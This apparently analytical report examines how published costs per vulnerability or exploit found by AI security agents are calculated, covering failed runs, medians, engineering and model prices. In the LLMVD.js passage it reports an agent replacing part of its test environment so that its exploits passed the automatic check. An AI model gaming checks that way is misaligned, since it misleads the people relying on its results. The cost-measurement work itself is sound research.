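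The number of runs matters because agents are inconsistent. Cloudflare says that one run of its bug-hunting agent finds only about half the bugs that several runs would. *Cost per Flag* (2026), by the tool maker pwnkit, reports a price of $5.20 per flag, based on a bill of $483.75 and 93 solved challenges. It also reports a cost of $0.48 per run, which implies about 1,000 runs. But it describes one attempt at each of 95 challenges with up to three retries, or at most 380 runs. Readers can't tell how many attempts the price covers, even though pwnkit publishes more detail than most companies.

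pwnkit does make a good argument against dividing by unverified findings, since an agent can lower its cost per finding by raising more false alarms. Duplicates have a similar effect. OpenAI's Linux search cost $1,038 per exploit but $1,280 per distinct flaw.

Finally, a typical cost may be a mean or a median. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists the cost of every task for one agent and one model, so readers can calculate either. Eight consecutive solved tasks cost between $0.94 and $13.56, with a mean of $5.74 and a median of $4.58.

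Forescout's figure does well on some of these points and badly on others.

| What to state | Forescout's "less than $0.70" |
|---|---|
| Model and date | DeepSeek 3.2, tested in 2026 |
| Scaffold | An agent in Visual Studio Code, a programming tool, with a terminal and analysis tools |
| Token prices | Missing for DeepSeek, although Forescout gives them for Opus 4.6 |
| Hints | Simple prompts; for OpenNDS, the kind of flaw to look for |
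| Target | Named, with the version of OpenNDS |
| Success test | Defined for each kind of task |
| Number of runs | Up to five per task in the basic tests, but no total |
| Spending limit | Missing |
| De-duplication | Not needed for success, since one serious flaw was enough |
| Mean or median | Neither: one total for all tasks, with no breakdown |

The biggest obstacle to comparison is that the 70 cents isn't broken down by task. DeepSeek found the flaws in the two code samples and found one in OpenNDS in one of five runs. It never wrote a working exploit, so there is no cost per exploit.

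Forescout also gives no total for Opus 4.6, so we don't know how much more its better results cost than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek used about 12 million tokens. That many tokens would cost at least $60 on Opus at list price, before caching discounts, but Opus may have needed more or fewer.

### What loose comparisons can support

People who use these figures anyway can reply that most decisions don't need a precise price. For example, someone deciding whether to patch a known flaw this week wants to know whether an attacker could afford an exploit, and the answer is the same whether the exploit costs $3 or $30.

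They can also argue that the scaffold is becoming less important. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, found that Claude Code, a general coding agent, solved 19 of 30 web hacking challenges, about as many as the agents they had built for such challenges. In August, PentesterLab (2026) reported that the security team Winfunc was removing parts of its scaffold because current models no longer needed such detailed instructions. Much of the spread in Lu and Chen's results comes from two agents that discard their history. Without any cost-saving method, the two general coding agents, OpenCode and Codex, differed by only a factor of three.

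That factor didn't hold for the 20 later tasks, for which Lu and Chen switched OpenCode to a cheaper DeepSeek model. OpenCode solved all 20 for $4.38, or 22 cents each, and Codex cost 36 times as much per success.

These experiments give a rough idea of how far apart two prices must be before the difference means something. The scaffold changed the cost by a factor of about 11 and the choice of tasks by about three. Together they could make one of two equally good models look more than 30 times as expensive as the other. Revelio's $16 per flaw and depthfirst's $48 differ by much less than that, so the figures don't show that Revelio is cheaper. LLMVD.js cost 5 cents per exploit, while OpenAI paid $1,280 per Linux flaw, more than 25,000 times as much. Scaffolds and task choice can't plausibly explain all of that difference, and taking over a Linux machine really does cost far more than exploiting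 a typical flawed Node.js package.

An order-of-magnitude estimate can also be wrong if it leaves out some costs. In *Why Mythos doesn't matter for us*, the security company Hacktron describes a research session that took about $200 in tokens and one to two days of a professional's time. At $100 an hour, that time would add $800 to $1,600, making the full cost five to nine times the token bill.

Repeated tests on one target avoid most of these problems. OpenAI's two Linux searches are the best example because they used the same harness. The cost per flaw fell by 59% between them. The two FFmpeg campaigns are a weaker example because they differed in agent and in count of severe flaws. Xint's three prices for one V8 flaw are also weaker because the company had already learned from its failure.

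Later testers can also save money by knowing where to look. Claude Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, and *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, recounts that Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE found it again with the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano for under $100. clearbluejar then tried two open models on the roughly 50 files in the affected part of FreeBSD, and at first both appeared to miss the flaw. The first search had no such short list, so part of the saving on a repeat comes from the original discovery.

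## Do the figures include failed runs?

Some published figures include the cost of failed runs, and others don't. The 2024 figure of $8.80 per exploit does, but it is easy to mistake for the cost of something else.

### Counting successes or counting flaws

Fang and colleagues ran their agent five times on each of 15 flaws, for a total of 75 runs. The runs cost an average of $3.52 each, or $264 in total. The agent succeeded in 40% of them, or 30 runs, so the cost per success was $8.80, including failed runs. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the 45 failures accounted for $158 of the total.

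The 30 successes came from only 13 flaws, because the agent exploited some flaws more than once. Dividing $264 by 13 gives $20.31 for each flaw the agent exploited at least once, compared with an average of $8.80 per successful run. The cost per flaw is closer to what an attacker wants to know, because a second exploit for the same flaw is worth little to them.

But an attacker would also stop after the first success on each flaw and wouldn't pay for all 75 runs. If each flaw's successes fell at random among its five runs, the agent would have needed 34 to 40 runs, depending on how the 30 successes were spread over the 13 flaws. That total includes ten runs on the two flaws it never exploited.

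| What someone wants to know | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The average cost of a successful run | $264 / 30 successes | $8.80 |
| The cost per exploited flaw, with five runs at every flaw | $264 / 13 flaws | $20.31 |
| The cost per exploited flaw, stopping at the first success | $120 to $141 / 13 flaws | $9 to $11 |

If each run had a 40% chance of success on every flaw, an agent that kept trying until it succeeded would need 2.5 runs on average, at a total cost of $8.80. The last figure is slightly higher because some flaws were harder than others and the agent used all its allowed runs on two of them without success.

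Those two flaws probably cost more per run than average. One was in a web application that the agent couldn't navigate, and the other had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused it. The agent took 38 and 36 steps per run on them, compared with an average of 24 for all 15 flaws, so they made up 13% of the runs but 20% of the steps.

Stopping early also requires a way to recognise success. Fang and colleagues checked every run by hand, and an attacker without an automatic check would have to do the same.

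The agent reached the better-known success rate of 87% only with five tries per flaw, so any cost per exploit based on that rate must include all five tries. Dividing $3.52, the cost of one try, by 87% gives about $4 per exploit, which is too low.

The same mistake is possible with newer results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview gained full code execution on 21 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. That count combines two versions of the test, with three attempts at each flaw in each version. The cost per exploited flaw would have to include all six attempts at each of the 41 flaws, or 246 in total.

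### Four prices for one agent

LLMVD.js, the agent that attacks Node.js packages, gets up to three attempts at a package and stops as soon as an automatic check reports a working exploit. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* reports costs of 8.9 cents per package, 5 cents per valid exploit and 8.4 cents per exploited package. Only the last figure leaves out failures.

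The paper gives enough detail to include those failures in the cost. The agent worked on 1,036 packages at 8.9 cents each, for a total of about $92, and produced valid exploits for 713 of them. Each exploited package therefore cost about 13 cents, roughly 50% more than the 8.4 cents.

Even the 13-cent figure depends on an unusual set of targets. The researchers already knew that 776 of the packages contained vulnerable code. They drew the other 260 from recent releases that a simple text search had flagged as suspicious. The agent's automatic check passed for 84 of these 260, but the researchers accepted only 36 after checking the exploits by hand.

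In some of the rejected cases, the agent had replaced part of the test environment to make its exploit work. In others, it had called code outside the package's public interface. The researchers think their strict rules may have led them to reject some real flaws.

If the 260 recent packages also cost 8.9 cents each, the total was about $23, or 64 cents for each of the 36 valid results. That is about 13 times the figure of 5 cents per exploit. The true cost was probably higher, because recent packages tend to be larger and the agent spends more on larger ones.

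### When almost every run fails

When an agent searches for unknown flaws, it finds nothing in most of its targets, so a run can cost a tiny fraction of what a success costs. Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured both costs in a study for Anthropic of smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money automatically.

GPT-5 ran once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities, using a simulated copy of the blockchain. An attempt counted as a success only if it left the agent with measurably more money. The whole search cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per contract. GPT-5 found two contracts it could exploit, so the cost per exploitable contract, including failed runs, was $1,738.

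The two exploits yielded $3,694 in simulated money, for an average net profit of $109 per exploit. With only two successes, the result could easily have been a loss. If GPT-5 had found only the flaw worth about $2,500, the search would have lost nearly $1,000.

The $1,738 figure is just as uncertain. Finding two flaws in one search is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a long-run average of about 0.24 to 7.2 flaws per search, so the cost per exploitable contract could be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000.

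Xiao and colleagues call their costs a rough upper bound. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and they expect attackers to avoid many of those by first checking a contract's code patterns and history. If a better filter had removed half the contracts and kept the two vulnerable ones, the cost per success would have fallen to about $870. But a filter can also remove vulnerable contracts. The study's own filters had already cut 9.4 million contracts to 2,849, partly by dropping those without public source code or with less than $1,000 available for trading.

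Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows that the price of a single lucky run can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then started agents on the highest-rated files and worked down the list, giving each agent a different file to focus on so that the agents wouldn't all report the same flaw.

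The campaign's thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total, or at most $20 each on average. The run that found the campaign's most critical flaw cost under $50. That flaw was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The campaign also produced several dozen other findings.

Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Anthropic couldn't know beforehand which run would succeed, so it also had to pay for the other 999.

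As with depthfirst's search of FFmpeg, the cost per flaw depends on which findings the buyer wants. A flaw as serious as this one cost up to $20,000, but for a maintainer who wanted every finding, the cost was up to $500 each if there were 40. The failed runs may also have some value to a maintainer, as weak evidence that a file is sound, but none to an attacker.

### Searching again for a known flaw

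An agent can miss a flaw even when it is reading the right code. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, measured how often this happens, using OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He used no agent or scaffold and instead sent the model some code and asked it to look for one type of memory error.

Heelan had already found such a flaw by hand. He gave o3 the roughly 3,300 lines of code around it and repeated the request 100 times. The model reported the flaw in 8 runs, found nothing in 66, and produced 28 false reports. These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off or some runs were counted twice. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

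Heelan then increased the code to about 12,000 lines and ran the test another 100 times. o3 found the known flaw in only one run, but in another it reported a similar flaw that he hadn't known about, which became CVE-2025-37899.

Heelan gives no dollar total, but he does give input token counts. Each run used about 27,000 input tokens in the first test and 100,000 in the second, for totals of 2.7 million and 10 million. That is about 340,000 tokens for each time o3 found the known flaw in the first test, and 10 million in the second. The second test used about 30 times as many tokens per find, although each run read less than four times as much code.

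At GPT-6.2 Astra's input price of $8 per million tokens, the input would cost about $22 for the first test, or $2.70 per detection, and about $80 for the second, which made one detection and also found the new flaw. The output, including the model's reasoning, would add to both costs.

A false report costs more than a miss because someone has to read it. Heelan estimates about one genuine report for every 50 worthless ones. If each report takes half an hour to check at $100 an hour, 50 worthless reports would cost $2,500, about 30 times as much as the input tokens in the larger test. In a reply to a reader, Heelan says it doesn't matter if 99% of a model's output is nonsense, as long as it can be filtered out automatically.

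o3 also had help in the first test because Heelan already knew about the flaw. He had worked out how much code the model would need to see to understand it, and sent that much. Someone searching for an unknown flaw can't do this.

Caleb Gross, a security researcher, had even more help from hindsight. In October 2025 he presented Slice, a tool that can find Heelan's flaw again for about $3 per run. Readers of Heelan's post already knew which part of the kernel to search and what to look for. Gross counts about 3,000 parts in the kernel. At $3 each, searching them all once would cost about $9,000.

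Gross spent most of his talk on how to decide where to search. His second tool, Raink, asks a language model to rank a few items at a time, then repeats the process with the highest-ranked ones. When he ranked the kernel's parts by how attractive they would be to attack, ksmbd was one of the results he singled out. A good ranking would save money by reducing the number of failed runs.

However, much research had already focused on ksmbd that year. Gross also says that he changes his instructions to the model when the ranking isn't what he expects. The result is therefore weak evidence that the tool would pick out a part of the kernel that nobody suspected.

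### Why a median over successes can mislead

Some studies report the typical cost of a successful run. Xiao and colleagues compared four generations of Claude models and found that the median number of tokens in a successful smart-contract exploit fell by 70.2%. They conclude that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money as six months earlier. But the median excludes failed runs, so this conclusion depends on those having become cheaper or rarer to the same degree.

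For example, suppose two agents each attack 100 targets and every failed run costs $10. The first agent succeeds 10 times at $2 each. Its median cost per success is $2, but its total cost is $920, or $92 per success. The second agent succeeds 50 times at $6 each. Its median is $6, but its total cost is $800, or $16 per success. A buyer who compared only the medians would choose the first agent, which costs nearly six times as much per success when failed runs are included.

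The first agent looks cheap because it succeeds only on easy targets and its $2 median leaves out failed runs. The median would still be $2 if the agent had failed 900 times instead of 90. Quantro's median of $2.83 per exploit could be misleading for the same reason.

For smart contracts, the median may understate the progress. In a year, the share of recent benchmark contracts that AI agents could exploit rose from 2% to almost 56%, so failures became much rarer. Newer models also succeed on harder contracts, which may take more tokens and push the median up. With failures included, the cost per exploit could have fallen by a factor of more than 3.4, but we would need each model's total spending to know.

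When a study gives prices only for its successes, a spending limit can put a ceiling on the cost per success with failures included. In Heelan's QuickJS experiment, the limit was about $30 per run at Opus 4.5's prices. If both agents had ten runs in each of the six scenarios, and GPT-5.2's tokens cost about the same, the 120 runs cost at most about $3,600, plus roughly $150 for the hardest scenario. The 40 or more exploits therefore cost at most about $94 each on average, including failed runs.

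### Failures that no average includes

Even a careful average covers only the targets the researchers kept. An attacker might spend money on a flaw before learning that it is as hard to reproduce as the ones Fang and colleagues dropped.

Xiao and colleagues recognised this problem in their own benchmark of 405 smart contracts, all of which real attackers had exploited. Ten models, with eight tries each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. The researchers say they can't work out the profit from such an attack because they had selected contracts they knew were vulnerable, so they ran the separate search that gave the $1,738.

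Cheng and colleagues later tested newer models on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, again with eight tries per contract. They give no cost per contract, and that figure would still exclude the cost of finding 12 vulnerable contracts among millions.

A cost figure can fairly leave out targets that the agent itself chose to skip, as long as it includes the cost of choosing. In Anthropic's test on known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview picked 40 from a list of 100 and succeeded on more than half of them. Its success rate on the full list might be little more than 20%, but an attacker could use the model in the same way and avoid paying for the other 60 attempts.

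Unpublished campaigns are harder to account for. Suppose four companies each spend $1,000 on a search, and one finds 20 flaws while the others find none. If only the successful company publishes its result, readers see a cost of $50 per flaw, although the four companies together spent $200 per flaw. Xint avoided this problem for its V8 flaw by publishing the failed $350 attempt along with its later, much lower costs.

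Carlini and colleagues reported the failures but not the cost of another test, in which they ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. The model took full control of the program on ten targets, or about one in 700 runs. The older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never did. If each run cost $20, the average for OpenBSD, each success would have cost about $14,000, though these runs may well have been shorter and cheaper than the OpenBSD ones.

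Carlini and colleagues scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times with Mythos Preview without producing a working remote exploit. The model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's other defences prevented it from exploiting them remotely. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that combined two to four flaws to give an ordinary user of the machine root access.

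This search found no remote exploits, so we can't calculate a cost per remote exploit, but we can estimate a minimum. If searches of this size found three remote exploits on average, the chance of finding none would be only about 5%. The true average is therefore probably below three, so the cost per remote exploit is probably more than a third of the search's total cost.

Anthropic hasn't published the total cost of the scans. If there were 3,000 scans at $20 each, they cost $60,000, and a remote Linux exploit from Mythos Preview would probably have cost more than $20,000. OpenAI's agents were looking for ways an ordinary user could become root, so its figure of $1,280 per Linux flaw isn't evidence that remote exploits cost less.

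## Who pays for the agent, the test machines and the model?

An API cost leaves out the work of building the agent and preparing its targets. People usually pay for this work once, so each finding's share of it depends on how many findings follow:

full cost per success = one-time cost / number of successes + cost per success

If a firm spends $150,000 on engineering, that adds $15,000 per finding over 10 findings, or about $158 over 948, the number of Linux flaws in OpenAI's October search. The table adds these amounts to two API costs from earlier searches, $48 per FFmpeg flaw and $1,280 per Linux flaw.

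| Findings | Engineering per finding | Full cost at $48 per flaw | Full cost at $1,280 per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15,000 | $15,048 | $16,280 |
| 948 | $158 | $206 | $1,438 |

For the small campaign, the API cost is a tiny part of the total. For the large one, leaving out engineering omits 11% of the total cost if each flaw took $1,280 of tokens, but 77% if each took $48. Campaigns with the lowest published prices per flaw must therefore find the most flaws before their engineering cost is small enough to ignore.

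The cost can also be spread over later campaigns. OpenAI used the same harness for its July and October searches, which together found at most 1,114 different flaws. Divided by 1,114, the hypothetical $150,000 would be about $135 per flaw.

### How much engineering the agents needed

Fang and colleagues wrote 91 lines of code for their 2024 agent, including logging and debugging statements. They used LangChain, a public framework, for the loop of reasoning and tool use, along with OpenAI's Assistants API. In a 1,056-token prompt, they encouraged the agent to be creative and not give up. The agent worked alone and had no separate planner.

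A programmer could probably write such an agent in a day or two. But at $100 an hour, two days would cost $1,600, or $123 for each of the 13 flaws the agent exploited. That is six times the $20.31 spent on tokens per flaw.

Anthropic used an equally simple design for much larger searches. Carlini and colleagues put the target program and its source code in a container with no internet access, started Claude Code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking for a security vulnerability. The only other steps were ranking the files and having a final agent judge whether each report was "real and interesting". The team had already spread some of the scaffold's cost over earlier searches.

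Claude Code is a large program, and Anthropic spreads its development cost over everyone who uses it. Outside users pay their share through token prices or a subscription.

The pipeline behind OpenAI's Linux search took more work to build, because someone had to write instructions and checks for each stage, from choosing code to writing patches, and make the stages work together. The $1.2 million API cost doesn't include wages for this work. Even if the engineering had cost $1 million, it would have added only $1,055 to the cost of each of the 948 flaws.

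### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best evidence about expensive systems comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA awarded each of them $2 million (DARPA, 2024). The money was for another year of work on the systems, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

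DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task, not per vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one successful submission, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle that links them. Kathleen Fisher of DARPA also describes it as a cost per successful task.

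The seven teams spent $359,000 on models and computers in the final. By DARPA's count, they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones. Each distinct flaw cost about $5,000, or 33 times the $152. The teams spent part of that money finding the same flaws as each other.

The $152 average is also hard to reproduce. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successful submissions. If every team had submitted one proof, one patch and one bundle for every planted flaw, and had correctly assessed all 13 bug reports, there would have been fewer than 1,500. DARPA may have counted repeated submissions or calculated the average another way. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, describes one system that produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before it crashed.

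Trail of Bits spent $39,600 in the final and found 28 flaws, at about $1,400 each. If we also spread its $2 million award over those flaws, that adds a one-time cost of roughly $71,400 per flaw, about 50 times the cost of running the system.

That figure is only a rough guide, because the award doesn't show what the company spent and the system can still be used after the contest. If it went on to find 10,000 flaws, the same $2 million would add only $200 to the cost of each. The awards were also part of a larger programme, and DARPA puts the prizes over the whole contest at more than $29 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final and the work leading up to it, but the scored round used only $82,000 worth.

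Much of the engineering went into keeping the systems running, but they often failed anyway. The final lasted about 143 hours, and the second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues found that a single basic technique could trigger or patch about half of the planted flaws. They estimate that a system applying such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

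### Test machines and targets

Computers cost the teams far more than models did. Of the $359,000, only 23% went on model use. Trail of Bits gives the split for each team, including these:

| Team | Models | Computers | Models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | $73,900 | 28% |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | $18,500 | 53% |
| Theori | $11,500 | $20,300 | 36% |
| Shellphish | $2,900 | $54,900 | 5% |
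| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 | $38,700 | 3% |

Trail of Bits and 42-b3yond-6ug spent almost the same in total, but 42-b3yond-6ug's API costs were 19 times lower. Its system searched for flaws mainly by fuzzing, which needs many processors, and used language models for supporting tasks.

Agents that rely mostly on a model probably spend a smaller share on computers. OpenAI charges 36 cents an hour for a small container, so a thousand four-hour runs would cost $1,440. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost up to $20,000 in tokens. Computers would add less than a tenth to that bill, unless the target needed much larger machines.

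Large programs can also fill a disk. Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, has 4.9 million lines of code. Its build in the contest produced 47 test programs of 455 MB each, or about 21 GB. Zhang and colleagues report that builds like this left some systems without enough disk space or memory. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

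Setting up a target can cost more than attacking it. Fang and colleagues couldn't reproduce some published flaws because the container was broken or nobody had listed the other software the program needed. For the CVE-Bench benchmark, researchers usually spent 5 to 24 hours setting up each of 40 flaws. At $100 an hour, that is $20,000 to $96,000, while all of an agent's runs on the same 40 flaws cost a few hundred dollars at most. An attacker interested in one program would have to set up only that one.

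People who run a model on their own hardware buy the hardware once instead of paying for API use. The review in which a local model found the phpIPAM flaw would have cost $120 at Heelan's price for Opus 4.5. If a machine with suitable graphics cards costs $12,000, it would pay for itself after 100 reviews of that size, ignoring electricity.

### Twenty hours of steering

The person operating the agent can cost more than the model. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), a researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write an exploit for the chat application Discord, which contained a copy of Chrome that was nine major versions out of date. The exploit ran a program of the researcher's choice. The work took a week, used 2.33 billion tokens and cost $2,283 at API prices.

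The $2,283 includes the cost of failed attempts. In 22 sessions, the model tried 27 approaches that didn't work before it found one that did. A real attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit to users.

The researcher spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends, by stopping sessions that were going in circles and eventually choosing the flaw to exploit because the model kept picking unsuitable ones. Hacktron values this time at $4,000, or $200 an hour, which raises the total to $6,283. Labour was nearly two thirds of the cost, and would still have been almost half at $100 an hour.

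Steering is a recurring cost, because the next exploit may need just as much of it. The researcher could reuse the harness, but this campaign produced only one exploit, so the cost of that exploit would include the whole cost of building the harness. The harness had to let the model test its work, remember what had already failed and coordinate several sessions, and the post calls it one of the hardest parts of the experiment.

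Better models need less steering. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find and exploit a flaw overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning. They don't say how often this failed, so this example shows that the 20 hours are sometimes unnecessary, but we can't tell from it how much labour a typical exploit now needs.

### Why the list price is not the true cost

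Even the API cost may differ from what anyone paid if it is calculated by multiplying total tokens by the list price. Hacktron's 2.33 billion tokens would have cost at least $11,650 at Opus 4.6's full input price of $5 per million tokens. The actual bill was about 80% lower, probably because most of the tokens were cached input.

Some of the savings take engineering work. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) describes what the company did after the cost per run of its AI code reviewer doubled. Its engineers studied where the tokens went, made better use of caching and sent each job to a suitable model. Without this work, the reviews would have cost about three times as much. The engineers' time is a one-time cost that lowers the cost of every later run, but it might not be worth it for a small campaign.

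OpenAI also gives a discount to customers who can wait for their results. A security firm searching old code for flaws can usually wait, but an attacker trying to exploit a newly patched flaw before other people install the patch probably can't.

List prices can also change faster than researchers publish. OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 26 June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Five weeks later, it cut both prices by 80% (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). A search that cost $1,000 in early July would have cost $200 in August using the same model and the same number of tokens.

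OpenAI's own cost of running Luna probably did not fall by that much in five weeks. Woolf notes that without the price cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost, so competition was probably part of the reason for it. The list price a customer pays may be well above or below what the provider spends.

Over longer periods, the price of a given ability has fallen even faster than the price of a given model. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, something that cost $100 a year ago would cost about $8 now. The estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so it may not hold for security. If it does, a published cost per exploit would be out of date within months. Engineers'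 wages would stay about the same, so the share of the full cost that API figures leave out would grow every year.

#### Subscriptions

Many people use agents through a monthly subscription and don't pay per token. Their cost per finding is the subscription fee divided by the number of findings that month. If a researcher pays $100 for the month and finds 20 flaws, each one costs $5, whatever the tokens would have cost through the API.

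Usage limits keep work on a subscription from scaling up. *I burned all my tokens researching how to save tokens* (Kotrys, 2026) describes a research job, unrelated to security, that launched 111 agents and used up the limit of a Claude Max 5x subscription in 30 minutes. The job had checked 25 of 123 claims and produced no final result, and Kotrys had to wait a few hours for the limit to reset. A subscription may be the cheapest way to study one program, but it would be a slow way to search thousands of files.

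#### Prices for models that few people can buy

The $1.2 million for OpenAI's Linux search is partly notional because the model was unreleased, so OpenAI was in effect charging itself, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. Its real expense was running its own computers, which may have cost more or less than $1.2 million. The figure is more useful as an estimate of what a customer would pay if OpenAI sold the model at that price.

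Most attackers couldn't buy the model at that price anyway. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to approved defenders, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. Someone without approval would have to get around the restrictions, steal access or use a weaker model. A weaker model can cost much more per success. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 cost five times as much per exploit as GPT-5.5. For attackers, the prices of restricted models mostly indicate what they will pay once similarly capable models are on general sale.

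#### Training

Training a model is also a one-time cost, which the provider pays before selling any tokens. API prices may recover some of it. Free, downloadable models cost money to train too, but their users pay none of it directly.

It isn't clear how much of the training cost should be assigned to security work. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic would have paid for those improvements anyway to sell the model to programmers. Ordinary customers help cover that cost, so a single bug-hunting campaign's fair share is probably small. A model made for security work has fewer users to share the cost of any specialised training.

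### How much of this later users can skip

Once somebody publishes a scaffold, others can use it for free, which supports the view that exploits are cheap. General-purpose agents such as Claude Code may also make specialised scaffolds unnecessary, in which case an outsider's one-time cost could be close to zero.

All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge agreed to release their systems as open source, and Trail of Bits says anyone can download a version of its system, Buttercup, and run it on a laptop. Zhang and colleagues gave 63 flaws from the contest to Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, without adapting it for security. It correctly patched 33, two more than an agent designed for patching. The model cost $119.53 in total, or $3.62 per correctly patched flaw.

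But Claude Code had an easier job than the finalists. Zhang and colleagues gave it a proof of each flaw and a crash report, so it didn't have to find the flaws, and it didn't have to run unattended for six days. Two reviewers also had to check the patches by hand, because 20 of the 53 that passed the automatic tests were wrong. Checking both agents' patches took two person-weeks, or $8,000 at $100 an hour, while the two agents' tokens cost $341.

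For finding flaws, the strongest support comes from Anthropic's one-paragraph prompt and from Heelan, who found a Linux zero-day in 2025 by sending code to o3 with no scaffold. Both users were experts. Heelan already knew that part of the kernel well, and Anthropic's team focused on memory errors partly because it had long experience with them. A beginner could copy the prompt but would lack the judgement to decide where to use it.

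Writing exploits for hard targets gives weaker support. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview gained full code execution 21 times on a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and that only one other model managed it. That model succeeded on two flaws, and only with a proprietary scaffold, so a buyer without access to Mythos Preview would have needed private engineering to get even those two. Mythos Preview's result suggests that a stronger model can do without such help, which moves the cost from engineers' wages to tokens.

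The work of preparing targets is also partly public. In the semifinal, the contest's organisers had to do a lot of engineering for each program. For the final, they switched to programs in OSS-Fuzz, which already had build instructions and test programs. A company searching its own private software still has to prepare it first.

The finalists' systems are free, but Zhang and colleagues say they are hard for small teams to use because they were built for large groups of cloud computers and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. Some of the systems failed to start on programs that departed slightly from the usual OSS-Fuzz set-up. DARPA and its partner agency ARPA-H evidently expected such difficulties, since they added $1.4 million in prizes, or $200,000 per team, for using the finished systems on real software.

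## Is the agent cheaper than a human, and what is the exploit worth?

Whether $8.80 is cheap for an exploit depends on the comparison. Researchers usually compare the cost with the wages of a person who could have done the same work. They could also compare it with the price a software maker or broker would pay for the result.

### How long would a person take?

In its three 2024 studies, the University of Illinois group valued an expert's time at $50 an hour, or about $100,000 a year, and estimated how long the agent's work would take a person. For a flaw with a public description, the estimate was half an hour, or $25, which is 2.8 times the agent's $8.80.

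Fang and colleagues carried out several of the attacks on the test websites themselves and judged that an analyst would need about 20 minutes to check a site for a particular flaw. They assumed five attempts, which would cost about $80 in analyst time, compared with $9.81 per success for the agent. Zhu and colleagues assumed that an expert would need an hour and a half to explore a website, at a cost of $75, while their team of agents cost $24.39 per success.

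All three times are the researchers' guesses. The studies didn't time experts on the flaws that the agents attacked, and Fang and colleagues call their estimates "rough approximations". The table shows the ratio of human cost to agent cost if a person took half or twice as long as the researchers assumed.

| Task and assumed time | Half the time | Assumed time | Twice the time |
|---|---|---|---|
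| Known flaw, 30 minutes | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Web application without a description, 1.5 hours | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Test website, five checks of 20 minutes | 4.1 | 8.2 | 16.3 |

The agent is cheaper in every case, but sometimes not by much. An expert who could exploit a known flaw in less than 11 minutes would cost less than the agent.

The hourly rate matters as much as the time. The $50 covers only a salary, but a company that hires a consultant also pays for overheads and profit. Hacktron valued its researcher's time at $200 an hour. At that rate, half an hour costs $100, or 11 times as much as the agent.

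The comparison for known flaws also omits costs on both sides. The $25 for the expert leaves out failed attempts, although the agent's $8.80 includes the 60% of runs that failed. But the $8.80 excludes the time the researchers spent checking by hand whether each run had worked. The agent needed 2.5 runs per success, so if each check took six minutes at $50 an hour, checking would add $12.50 per success and raise the agent's cost to $21.30, not far below the $25. Zhu and colleagues concluded that a human expert would cost more than their agents, but not dramatically more.

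Happe and colleagues compared their agents' success rates with those of human penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems. The best agents did about as well as the humans. That suggests an agent could replace a tester on simple, misconfigured machines, but we can't say how much money that would save without knowing how many hours a tester takes.

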